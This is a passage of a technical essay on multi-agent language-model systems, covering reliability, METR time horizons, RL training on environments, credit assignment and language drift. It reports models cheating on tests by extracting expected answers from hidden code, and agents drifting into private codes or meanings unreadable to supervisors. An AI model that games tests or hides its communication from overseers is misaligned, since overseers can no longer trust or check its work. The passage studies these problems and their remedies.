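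In a star, one agent informs all the others. If every sender is wrong 5% of the time, an average of 0.5 robots in a team of ten are misinformed at any moment, whether they share one sender or each have their own. With separate senders that err independently, at least one robot is misinformed 40% of the time, but all ten are almost never misinformed at once. With a shared sender, all ten are misinformed together 5% of the time, and none are the rest of the time. The star is therefore better if any single error ruins the task, and worse if the team can tolerate a few errors but not ten at once.

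When every agent's work has to fit with every other agent's, the risk of a clash grows with the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a team of n agents. If each pair has a 1% chance of making incompatible assumptions, a team of four has a 6% chance of at least one clash and a team of ten has a 36% chance. With 50 agents and 1,225 pairs, a clash is practically certain. A model of this kind, fitted to CooperBench's success rates for two and three agents, predicts a success rate of about 28% for four. The measured rate was 30%, but three data points from 46 tasks are weak evidence for the model.

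This arithmetic helps explain why large teams keep their shared facts in a database or a graph of open tasks. If 50 agents each check their work against one common record, there are 50 connections to get right instead of the 1,225 between pairs of agents. But as with the hub of a star network, an error in the record reaches every agent that relies on it.

### Half the time and dependably

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on software tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long an agent can run unattended.

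*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of about 5.5. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, while the longest 80% horizon around that time was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about ten. If the ratio for today's best model lies between those two, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly three to five hours, and 80% success is still a weak standard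 of dependability.

Compounding error explains only part of the gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons. If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so it failed more often on short tasks than it would have at a constant rate. Some tasks are hard for a model for reasons other than length.

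METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Extending GPT-5's curve that far gives about 30 seconds, but the curve isn't accurate enough there to rely on. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for the models, so within that range a small change in a model's success rate changes its horizon a lot.

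The 50% figures are uncertain too. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the human timings and found that a systematic error in them could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden source code.

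Agents do worse on everyday work than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours inside OpenAI, compared with tasks of about a day on METR's benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates a wider gap at 80% success, with projected METR horizons 33 times OpenAI's internal one, but these projections are based on models' scores on other benchmarks. Success inside OpenAI also varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed 79% of the time at checking training runs but fail 75% of the time at complex code for running models.

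METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Delegated work usually depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, and agents in a team need the same context from each other. The internal figures are therefore probably the better guide to a team's reliability.

### What has improved and what has lagged

In Rabanser and colleagues' tests on τ-bench, the most recent models committed markedly fewer rule violations, such as changing a booking without authorisation. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, has also improved, but outcome consistency has hardly changed in two years of releases, and resistance to rewording has improved only modestly.

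Improving capability alone can eventually make a model reliable, because a very high average success rate leaves little room for variation between runs. If a model averages 99% over eight runs of each task, it must succeed in all eight runs on at least 92% of tasks, however the failures are distributed. At 90%, the guaranteed share is only 20%. Most agents doing complex work are still in the range where two models with the same average success rate can differ widely in consistency. The sample also ends with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it leaves open whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is more consistent. A high average doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures either, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall reliability score.

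Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Good calibration can hide poor discrimination. Suppose A gives 0.7 confidence to every "clear" report, and 70% of those reports are right. A is perfectly calibrated, but B needs a probability above 0.8 to enter, so it always waits. If A could instead mark half of its "clear" reports as 95% certain and the rest as 45%, its average confidence would be the same, but B could enter on the confident half and gain an average of 7.5 each time.

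## Training the language model on the environment

Pretraining fits a model to text, so a direct remedy for weak grounding is to continue training it on what happens when it acts. The language model itself becomes the policy, and RL changes its weights according to the reward. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called GLAM (Grounded Language Models). One decision works as follows:

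1. The harness writes the goal, the permitted actions and the recent observations into a prompt.
2. For each permitted action, it multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to the action's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.
3. It rescales these products so that they add up to 1, then samples an action.
4. The environment returns a new observation and possibly a reward.
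5. After a batch of attempts, an RL algorithm updates the weights.

Scoring a fixed list of actions prevents the model from choosing one that the environment doesn't accept. A model that writes its own actions might keep trying to add cucumber to a salad when the kitchen has none. But scoring takes more computation, because the model has to process every permitted action at every step.

The update follows the policy gradient:

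∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) · cₜ ].

J is the expected return, θ is the weights, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took after observation oₜ. ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The update makes an action more probable if its learning signal cₜ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The signal is usually the *advantage*, which is the return minus the return that a value function, or critic, predicted for that situation. GLAM uses PPO, which also limits how much one update can change an action's probability.

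Suppose Robot A's reports are always right and Robot B starts by entering the corridor half the time. After "clear", entering yields 10 and waiting yields 0, so a well-trained critic predicts 5, and the advantages are +5 for entering and −5 for waiting. After "blocked", the advantages are −20 for entering and +20 for waiting. B therefore learns to obey both messages. If A's accuracy were only 0.6, a "clear" report would be right 78% of the time and entering would be worth −1.1 on average, so B would learn to wait whatever A said. B learns from the reward how far to trust this particular sender, which it could not have learned from pretraining text.

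### Correcting for the length of actions

An action's score is the product of its words' probabilities, which shrinks with each added word, so actions with long names tend to score lower than those with short names. Suppose B has read "clear", and the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.2. It gives the four words of "drive into the corridor" probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, whose product is 0.108. After rescaling the two scores to sum to 1, B enters only 35% of the time, although every word of the longer action was more probable than "wait".

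Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, correct this in a system called TWOSOME. They divide the log-probability of an action by its number of words, W:

score(a) = (1/W) log P(a | prompt).

This amounts to using the geometric mean of the word probabilities. "Drive into the corridor" now gets 0.108^(1/4), or about 0.57, while "wait" stays at 0.2, so B enters 74% of the time.

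Dividing by the number of tokens instead would overcorrect. TWOSOME's model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first token typically has a probability below 0.2, but the second then has a probability of 0.9–0.99, because hardly anything else can follow. If the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.95, the whole word has a probability of 0.095. Averaging the log-probabilities over the two tokens raises the word's score to 0.31, only because of how the model splits it.

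RL can in principle correct a bad starting policy, but the policy collects its own training data, so it gets little evidence about actions it seldom tries. TWOSOME found the best policy in all four tasks with word normalisation, but without normalisation it learned quickly at first and then suddenly got much worse in three of them.

### What GLAM and TWOSOME learned

Carta and colleagues used RL to train Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, in BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in words. The agent had to find objects, carry them to other objects or unlock a door with a key of the right colour, in a room with eight irrelevant objects. It succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps. After 1.5 million steps, a version of the network that kept only the pretrained word embeddings was still below 20%, and a conventional PPO agent, which received symbols instead of text,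 had almost reached 40%. Pretraining therefore made RL much faster, even though it had not included this environment.

The trained agent coped well with new nouns, and invented names such as "faze dax" reduced its success rate by only 13%. Replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", reduced it by 87%. When Carta and colleagues translated a simple navigation task into French, the agent succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random actions. It had learned how descriptions of positions relate to movement, but its behaviour depended heavily on the exact command words. A builder who rewords the harness after training may therefore have to retrain the agent.

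Carta and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more by acting in the environment than by imitating an expert. On the navigation task, the RL agent succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained to imitate a perfect scripted player. The margin of error on the imitator's score was 7 points, so this is fairly weak evidence that RL works better.

TWOSOME used a larger model, LLaMA-7B, but left its weights unchanged and trained only 4.2 million added weights, along with a small critic. In Overcooked, the model had to learn rules that contradict ordinary experience, for example, that a cutting board holds only one item. It learned the best policy from 10,000 samples in an easy salad task and 80,000 in a harder one. A PPO agent trained from scratch settled on worse policies, and in the harder task it took more than 500,000 steps to do so.

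In a simulated home, a TWOSOME agent learned to fetch a pancake and heat it in the microwave. Tan and colleagues then asked it to take crisps and milk to the living room, turn on the television and sit down. The agent couldn't operate the television with both hands full, so it had to put something down first. It succeeded 97% of the time, while the same model without RL hardly ever did. RL training had little effect on the model's scores on four general language benchmarks.

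Despite these gains in sample efficiency, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a language model takes far more time and computation than training a PPO agent from scratch, because each step of the PPO agent's small network requires so little computation.

### Learning from observations as well as rewards

Many environments give a reward only at the end of a task. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a critic. An attempt's advantage is its return minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward, even though the eight attempts record how the environment responds.

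EnvRL, which Wang and colleagues tested on the ALFWorld household tasks and the WebShop shopping tasks, also learns from those records. It adds two losses to the RL loss:

L_SP = −E[log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

L_ID = −E[log p(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

Here *s* is the text the agent observes. L_SP trains the model to predict the next observation, and L_ID, the inverse-dynamics loss, trains it to infer which action led from one observation to the next. Both losses have the same weight, which starts at 0.1 or 0.2, depending on model size, and gradually falls to 0 so that the reward dominates later training.

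The table gives success rates for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| With next-state prediction | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| With inference of the action | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| With both | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| With both, at a constant weight | 74.2% | 62.8% |

Either loss by itself gave most of the improvement in WebShop, but neither helped much without the other in ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues suggest that inferring actions is too easy in ALFWorld because the observations already reveal them. The 4.6-point gain in ALFWorld is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was almost 4 points. But EnvRL improved the score by 1.1 to 10.2 points in all eight combinations of two model sizes, two RL algorithms and two benchmarks, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

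The extra losses added only 1.6 seconds per training step, compared with 154.6 seconds for running the agent in the environment. On average, EnvRL needed about 69% as many training steps to reach ordinary RL's final score. It also helped in unfamiliar rooms with new types of object, where the small model's success rate with GRPO rose from 61.2% to 64.4%. A starting weight of 0.4 removed nearly all of the benefit for this model, so the weight needs to be chosen carefully.

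EnvRL trains one agent, and both of its losses are harder to apply to a team. Robot B's own observation of the corridor is always blank, so B learns nothing from predicting it unless the observation includes A's messages. When something changes, a teammate may have caused it, in which case B's actions don't explain the change.

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) train a model on questions about its partner in a two-player game. The model must predict the partner's payoff from a given pair of actions, or work out from the payoff which action the partner chose. It earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The games are classic ones such as the prisoner's dilemma, whose rules fit into a small table, so the right answers are easy to write down. The approach may be harder to apply where nobody can do that.

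### Whose message earned the reward?

Language models that haven't been trained on the task have much room to improve in unfamiliar team environments. In *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026), 13 such models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward. But training a team raises the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each agent's actions or messages contributed to a shared reward.

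Suppose A wrongly reports "clear", B obeys, and the team loses 40. If both agents learn from this shared reward, the update makes A's false report less likely, but it also makes B less likely to obey "clear", even though obeying is normally right. Enough repetitions will correct this, because most "clear" reports are followed by a gain of 10, but larger teams need more repetitions. If ten agents contribute equally and independently to the variation in the reward, each accounts for only a tenth of it, and needs roughly ten times as many runs to learn its own effect as precisely as it would from a separate reward.

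Liu, Liang and colleagues argue in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that separate rewards for each agent become complicated when they have to encourage collaboration. They instead treat the models as a cooperative team and train them with a multi-agent form of GRPO, which *Improved Multi-Agent Collaboration with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* calls MAGRPO.

A central critic can make the shared reward more informative. During training, it receives every agent's observations and actions, while each agent still acts only on its own observations. Suppose A is wrong 10% of the time and B always follows A's report. In a blocked corridor, the critic predicts a reward of −4 before A reports and −40 after A sends "clear". The false report therefore has an advantage of −36, and B's decision to enter has an advantage of 0.

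FAMA (Functionally-Aligned Multi-Agents), which Slumbers and colleagues developed in 2023, combines such a critic with natural-language messages. According to Sun and colleagues, the system fine-tunes the language model while the agents act, to fit its pretrained knowledge to the task. The test environments were BabyAI-Text and Traffic Junction, the simulated road junction on which CommNet's cars exchanged vectors. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) points out that a human supervisor can read such messages without a separate decoder, although training for reward can gradually change their wording.

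More recent results also favour a central critic on long tasks or tasks with sparse rewards. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (2026) compares it with giving each agent its own critic and with Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the returns of complete attempts. Both alternatives did worse on such tasks. The separate critics had difficulty converging, and the Monte Carlo methods needed many more samples.

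### Crediting a message by changing it

Another way to assign credit is to compare the team's result with the result after removing one agent, as Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They tested this on mathematics problems, with one agent that thinks and another that solves. Assigning credit this way often improved the pair's results, but the gains varied across models and datasets. They also warn that a shared reward can encourage free-riding, since an agent that contributes nothing receives the same reward as its partner.

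The same comparison works for single messages, but the result depends on which alternative is chosen. The table assumes that B obeys every message and waits if it gets none.

| A's message | Corridor | Team reward | Credit compared with silence | Credit compared with the opposite message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | Clear | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Clear" | Blocked | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| "Blocked" | Blocked | 0 | 0 | 40 |
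| "Blocked" | Clear | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the message is removed, B still waits, so a true "blocked" gets no credit and a false one gets no blame. Replacing it with the opposite message distinguishes the two. A system called C3 estimates credit by removing or replacing individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, lists C3 as the only method in its collection that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. Each estimate requires extra runs or a model that predicts their outcome, which takes a lot of computation in a team that sends thousands of messages.

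*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) reduces computation by training only the speakers. The speakers have different views of a scene and send messages to a listener, which answers a multiple-choice question. Their reward is the probability that a fixed copy of the listener assigns to the correct answer, so scoring a set of messages takes only one pass through the model. A probability also provides more information than a right-or-wrong result. Some versions of the method add a correction for each speaker, based on how much that probability changes when its message is removed.

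In this set-up, the reward directly measures whether a message is useful to its reader. But if the listener can answer a question without any view of the scene, the speakers earn the reward even if their messages are useless. Training A only on days when the corridor is clear, with a B that always enters, would have the same fault.

### Assigning credit in words

Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid interface, so a builder cannot compute policy gradients for them. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) changes the agents' instructions instead of the weights. Each agent's policy is text in its prompt. After several complete attempts, a language model acting as a central critic reads the full record and assesses each agent's contribution in writing. Another model call turns each assessment into suggested changes. Further calls combine the suggestions from all the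 attempts and rewrite the agent's policy.

These steps imitate a policy-gradient update without a numerical gradient. In the corridor, the critic might write that A reported "clear" from an old camera frame, and the update might add "Check the time of the frame before you report" to A's instructions. A person can read that rule and delete it if it is wrong.

Yao and colleagues compared LangMARL with seven other prompting methods, including some that also revise their prompts after feedback. In five Overcooked kitchens, with agents built on GPT-4o mini, LangMARL's average reward was 5% to 13% higher than the best alternative's. In Pistonball, a team of 10 to 20 pistons moves a ball across the screen, and each piston sees only the area around itself. With 20 pistons, LangMARL scored 22.9 and the best alternative scored 14.3. Giving all agents the same team-level feedback, instead of crediting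 each one individually, lowered the scores in both games.

The critic's assessments are less reliable than counterfactual credit because a language model infers the causes from a transcript without rerunning the task with one action changed. Different models may also attribute the same failure to different causes, as in the MAESTRO tests. Yao and colleagues identify long tasks as another weakness, since an early action may affect the result only hundreds of steps later. Both games score movements and cooking actions, so the experiments give little direct evidence that the method improves messages.

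*CoopReflect* (2025) applies a similar idea to cars that talk to each other. Each car's policy takes the car's observations and the messages it has received, and produces a new message and a driving command. The method improves this policy by changing the text in the model's context, again without changing the weights.

*Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective* (Park, Kang and Kwon) addresses a related problem, where decisions that look reasonable to each agent gradually weaken the team's coordination. Its system adds a coordinator that builds a shared context from the agents' information. This may leave fewer mistakes to assign blame for, but the team then depends on that shared context being correct.

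### When this training is worth the cost

Training on the environment needs a fast simulator where collisions do no damage, because the agent learns by failing. If B starts by entering half the time regardless of what A says, it drives into a blocked corridor in 15% of decisions. At that rate, even the 10,000 samples that TWOSOME needed for its easiest salad task would include up to 1,500 collisions. EnvRL trained for 150 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 19,200 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, one physical robot would have to run continuously for almost 27 days. Pretrained knowledge can reduce the number of attempts needed. In *Data-efficient Multi-agent Spatial Planning with LLMs*, fine-tuned models that assigned taxis to passengers outperformed existing methods with 50 times fewer interactions.

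The reward also has to measure everything that matters. If the simulator counts B's completed trips but not its collisions, RL will teach B to enter every time. Robot tasks and software with good tests can usually be measured well enough. There is no suitable measure for a task like "write a good design document", and using a language model to grade the work adds that model's errors to the training.

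A trained policy also depends on the environment staying much the same. In the changing corridor from the delay test, B learns to act on "clear" reports up to four steps old. If restocking then makes the corridor change faster, B will keep acting on reports that are now too old, and entering on a four-step-old report loses about 4 on average. Training on both ordinary and restocking days helps if the prompt includes which kind of day it is. If the rules change every week, rewriting the policy text will usually be quicker than retraining the weights. If the robot needs dozens of decisions per second, the language model is probably too slow to be the policy, and a separate controller is a better choice.

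Before training a model on the environment, it makes sense to test a current model without extra training. EnvRL's small trained model scored 77.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 60.3% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and newer models are much better at learning an environment's rules as they go. Training is most justified when the best current model still fails on the team's own tasks, or when it succeeds but is too slow or expensive to run and a small trained model could replace it.

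## Keeping messages readable while training for reward

Training for reward does not by itself keep words at their ordinary meanings. If Robot A and Robot B learn together and both come to swap the meanings of "clear" and "blocked", they still earn the full reward of 7 per decision, and the policy-gradient update does not distinguish this code from English. But a new robot or a supervisor checking the log would take every message to mean its opposite.

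*Language drift* occurs when training for reward moves a model's wording or word meanings away from ordinary human language. A pair of pretrained agents is unlikely to swap word meanings completely, because the ordinary meanings already work and a half-finished swap loses reward. Drift is more likely to happen through small changes that leave reward the same or raise it slightly.

### Negotiators and picture games

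In an early case, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. They first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used RL to improve its score in practice negotiations. When they updated both agents during practice, the language diverged from English, so they froze one agent and trained the other with one update on human dialogues after every four RL updates. Mixing the two kinds of training later became known as "supervised self-play". *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review, describes it as a regulariser that stops one learning task from overwhelming the other.

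These precautions mostly worked. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 after RL, and Lewis and colleagues note that some of the rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. But their toughest negotiator, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message, often used "I agree" or "Deal" to introduce a counter-offer instead of to accept one, which frustrated its human partners. People rarely go on bargaining after those words, so the model had probably learned that saying them makes an offer more likely to be accepted.

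Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured drift directly. In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener has to pick out the scene described. The table gives success rates on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

| How the speaker learned | With the listener it trained with | With people |
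|---|---|---|
| Reward only, from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for leaving the original wording | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among 20 finished captions | 83% | 86% |

Success with a training partner was a poor predictor of success with people. Without the penalty, the captioner ended up repeating the word "camping". With the penalty, it wrote sentences, but people still understood it less well than before any training for reward. The speaker that did best with people kept its captioner frozen and learned only which caption to send. This prevents training from changing the wording, but it doesn't help if none of the 20 captions suits the situation.

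Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. *Structural* drift makes messages ungrammatical. *Semantic* drift makes them wrong about the scene, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. *Pragmatic* drift leads the partner to infer something from a message that a person would not, and it is harder to spot because the message is still fluent and true.

To isolate pragmatic drift, one experiment limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the correct scene. When RL changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, the agent listener picked the correct scene 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When RL also changed both agents' vision networks, the agent listener rose to 96% and human listeners fell to 88%. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, yet the agent listener chose correctly. The agents had evidently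 attached an extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

### Penalising distance from the original model

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its original wording. Let π₀(m) be the probability that the original model gives to message m, π(m) the probability after training and r(m) the reward. The training objective becomes

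J(π) = Σ π(m) r(m) − b · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(m) log(π(m)/π₀(m)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The weight b sets the price of moving away.

This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(m) = π₀(m) exp(r(m)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, one can rewrite the objective as J(π) = b log Z − b · KL(π‖π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at 0, when π equals π\*.

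Suppose, for example, that a plain message has an original probability of 0.9 and a reward of 1.0, and a private code has an original probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1.2. The code's reward might be higher because, for instance, it is shorter and reaches B sooner.

| Penalty weight b | Share of messages in the private code | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.09 |
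| 0.05 | 86% | 1.17 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 1.20 |

The code makes up more than half of the messages once b falls below about 0.09. Its share depends on its extra reward divided by b, so if all rewards are multiplied by ten, b must be too to keep the share the same. If the code and the plain message earned the same reward, the code's share would stay at 10% for any positive b. If there were also no penalty, every mixture of the two would be equally good, and training could settle on any of them by chance.

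The penalty compares probabilities, not meanings, so it can miss a change in what a word tells the other agent. Suppose the original A describes an empty corridor as "clear" half the time and "free" the other half. After joint training, it writes "free" only when someone is walking towards the corridor, and B has learned to wait when it reads that word. Both words are still true and common English, so a person reading the log would see nothing unusual. Always picking one of two equally likely words adds only b × log 2, or about 0.69b, to the penalty, which the reward for an avoided collision easily exceeds.

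### Three theorems about drift

Drift now also affects *reasoning traces*, the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives mild and severe examples. Claude models habitually write sentences such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge." A fragment of GPT-5's private reasoning that METR uncovered contains the line "Ear illusions", which has no apparent connection to the coding task.

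Sullivan and Koller study RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)) ],

where x is a prompt, P is the distribution of what people would write in response, and the average is over prompts that people write. Each response consists of a trace and an answer. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only need it to exist. The drift is large if the model gives a very low probability to things that people do write.

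They prove three theorems:

1. **RLVR allows unlimited drift.** From any starting model, there are training runs in which the reward never falls and drift grows without limit. The proof mixes the starting model with one that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As the share of the second model grows, the reward rises and so does the drift.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning does not.** If training keeps bringing the model closer to a fixed set of example texts, or at least no further away, drift has a finite upper limit. The examples are themselves a fixed distance from human language, and the model can't get arbitrarily far from them.
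3. **A cap on drift is a cap on reward.** For any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward.

The first theorem shows only what can happen, and training might never find the strange model in its proof. The theorem also assumes no penalty for divergence. With the penalty above and rewards between 0 and 1, training to the optimum cannot lower the probability of any text by more than a factor of exp(1/b), so drift can exceed the original model's by at most 1/b. This limit is very loose. At b = 0.05 it is 20, which allows the probability of an ordinary sentence to fall by a factor of almost 500 million.

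Sullivan and Koller take the third theorem to suggest that developers cannot make frontier models' reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. I don't think it shows that much, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people always write the same working for a problem but give a wrong answer 20% of the time. If a model copies the working word for word and answers correctly 99% of the time, its drift is 0.43. At 99.9% it is 0.88, and at 100% it is infinite, because the model never makes a mistake that people sometimes make. The theorem holds in this case even though the trace is exactly what a person would have written. By the same definition, a model that always gave one clear, correct explanation would have infinite drift.

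Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that on a problem people nearly always get wrong, a model that kept to human-like traces would write wrong working followed by right answers, so the working would no longer mean what it appears to mean. This is a fair point about such problems, but if people occasionally solve a problem, a model can learn to write their successful solutions every time. And a correct solution to a problem nobody has solved can still be in clear English, as a good mathematics paper is.

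The theorem also doesn't give the size of the trade-off. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that some tasks may need only minimal drift to reach a good enough reward. But they also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that switched between English and Chinese in its traces. A penalty for switching made the traces more readable but lowered performance. They are unsure whether switching languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

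### Drift in three small models

If a model can already solve a task some of the time, RL can make the successful behaviour more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. Sullivan and Koller expected drift mainly on tasks where sharpening isn't enough and the model has to discover new behaviour.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, using three small pretrained models without instruction tuning. Each model had five RL training runs and five runs of supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Qwen reached 79% accuracy after RL, but most of its gain came from learning to stop after its first answer instead of inventing more questions. Llama rose only to 23% and Gemma to 12%, but both started near zero, so they had more to learn.

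To measure legibility, the researchers cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models tried to guess the answer without seeing the question. The table summarises the difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning across all cut-off points. Negative numbers mean the RL traces were harder to follow.

| Reader | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
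| Three other instruction-tuned models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same model from other runs of the same kind | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller found a similar pattern when they compared checkpoints with about the same accuracy. The second row is more surprising. For both Llama and Gemma, models from different RL runs had the same starting weights and the same problems, yet they understood each other less well than the supervised models did. The RL models seem to have drifted in different directions.

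Some of the traces show that rewarding only the answer lets errors in the working go unpenalized. One Llama model that had to subtract 2 from 25 wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and earned full reward. Another trace called $100 the "total cost of the dog", although the problem gave only the price of grooming it.

The experiment supports the hypothesis, but not very strongly. Only one of the three models, Qwen, mainly sharpened, and it differs from the others in many other ways. The legibility score may also partly measure the order of the text. In the published examples, RL-trained models often restate each quantity from the question before calculating anything, so a reader who has seen 60% of the trace may not have reached the important step. Most of these examples are awkward but readable. Sullivan and Koller say that the traces did not become as illegible as those of some frontier models, and that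 they have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

### From private reasoning to messages

Sullivan and Koller studied traces that only the model itself needed to use, so applying their results to messages between agents is an inference. Unlike these traces, a message earns a reward only if another agent responds to it well. How much this protects readability depends on whether that agent is also learning.

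If B's weights are frozen, A can't invent any code it likes, because B must already be able to interpret it. The strange model in the first theorem's proof would get no reward for sending B the least human-like text available. But a frozen language model can interpret some text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite work in which prompting was enough to make models compress text into a form that people couldn't read but the models could still use. Freezing B therefore doesn't guarantee that people can read A's messages.

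If A and B learn together, the pair resembles one model writing notes to itself, so the argument behind the first theorem should carry over. Any code works as long as both agents adopt it. The result for different training runs would then suggest that agents trained in separate teams may misread each other even though both write something like English, as the older learned channels failed with new partners.

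In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues tested this directly by retraining four speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. People's success rate rose from 69% to 75% with the penalised speaker, from 81% to 86% with one that chose among finished captions, and from 86% to 87% with another of that type. It fell from 71% to 68% with the speaker that learned captions and reward together. Each score in the main experiment came from 400 human judgements, and with samples of that size even the larger gains could be partly chance. Freezing the listener probably helps, but it did not solve the readability problem in this experiment.

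The same work suggests periodically giving A's messages to an untrained copy of B, or to a person, during joint training and comparing the resulting reward with the trained pair's. If the trained pair earns 7 per decision and the untrained reader earns 3, the messages now depend on something that only the trained B has learned. Messages can drift in ways that a single untrained reader still happens to interpret correctly, so it is worth testing with models from more than one developer and with some people.

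### Giving up words

Some researchers would stop trying to protect the words. In *latent communication*, one language model passes its internal numbers directly to another. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys 18 such systems, most of which send one of three things:

- **Embeddings** are the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. A system called CIPHER sends an average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by the probability the sender gave to each, instead of picking one token.
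- **Hidden states** are the vectors that pass between a model's layers, so they include some of its intermediate work.
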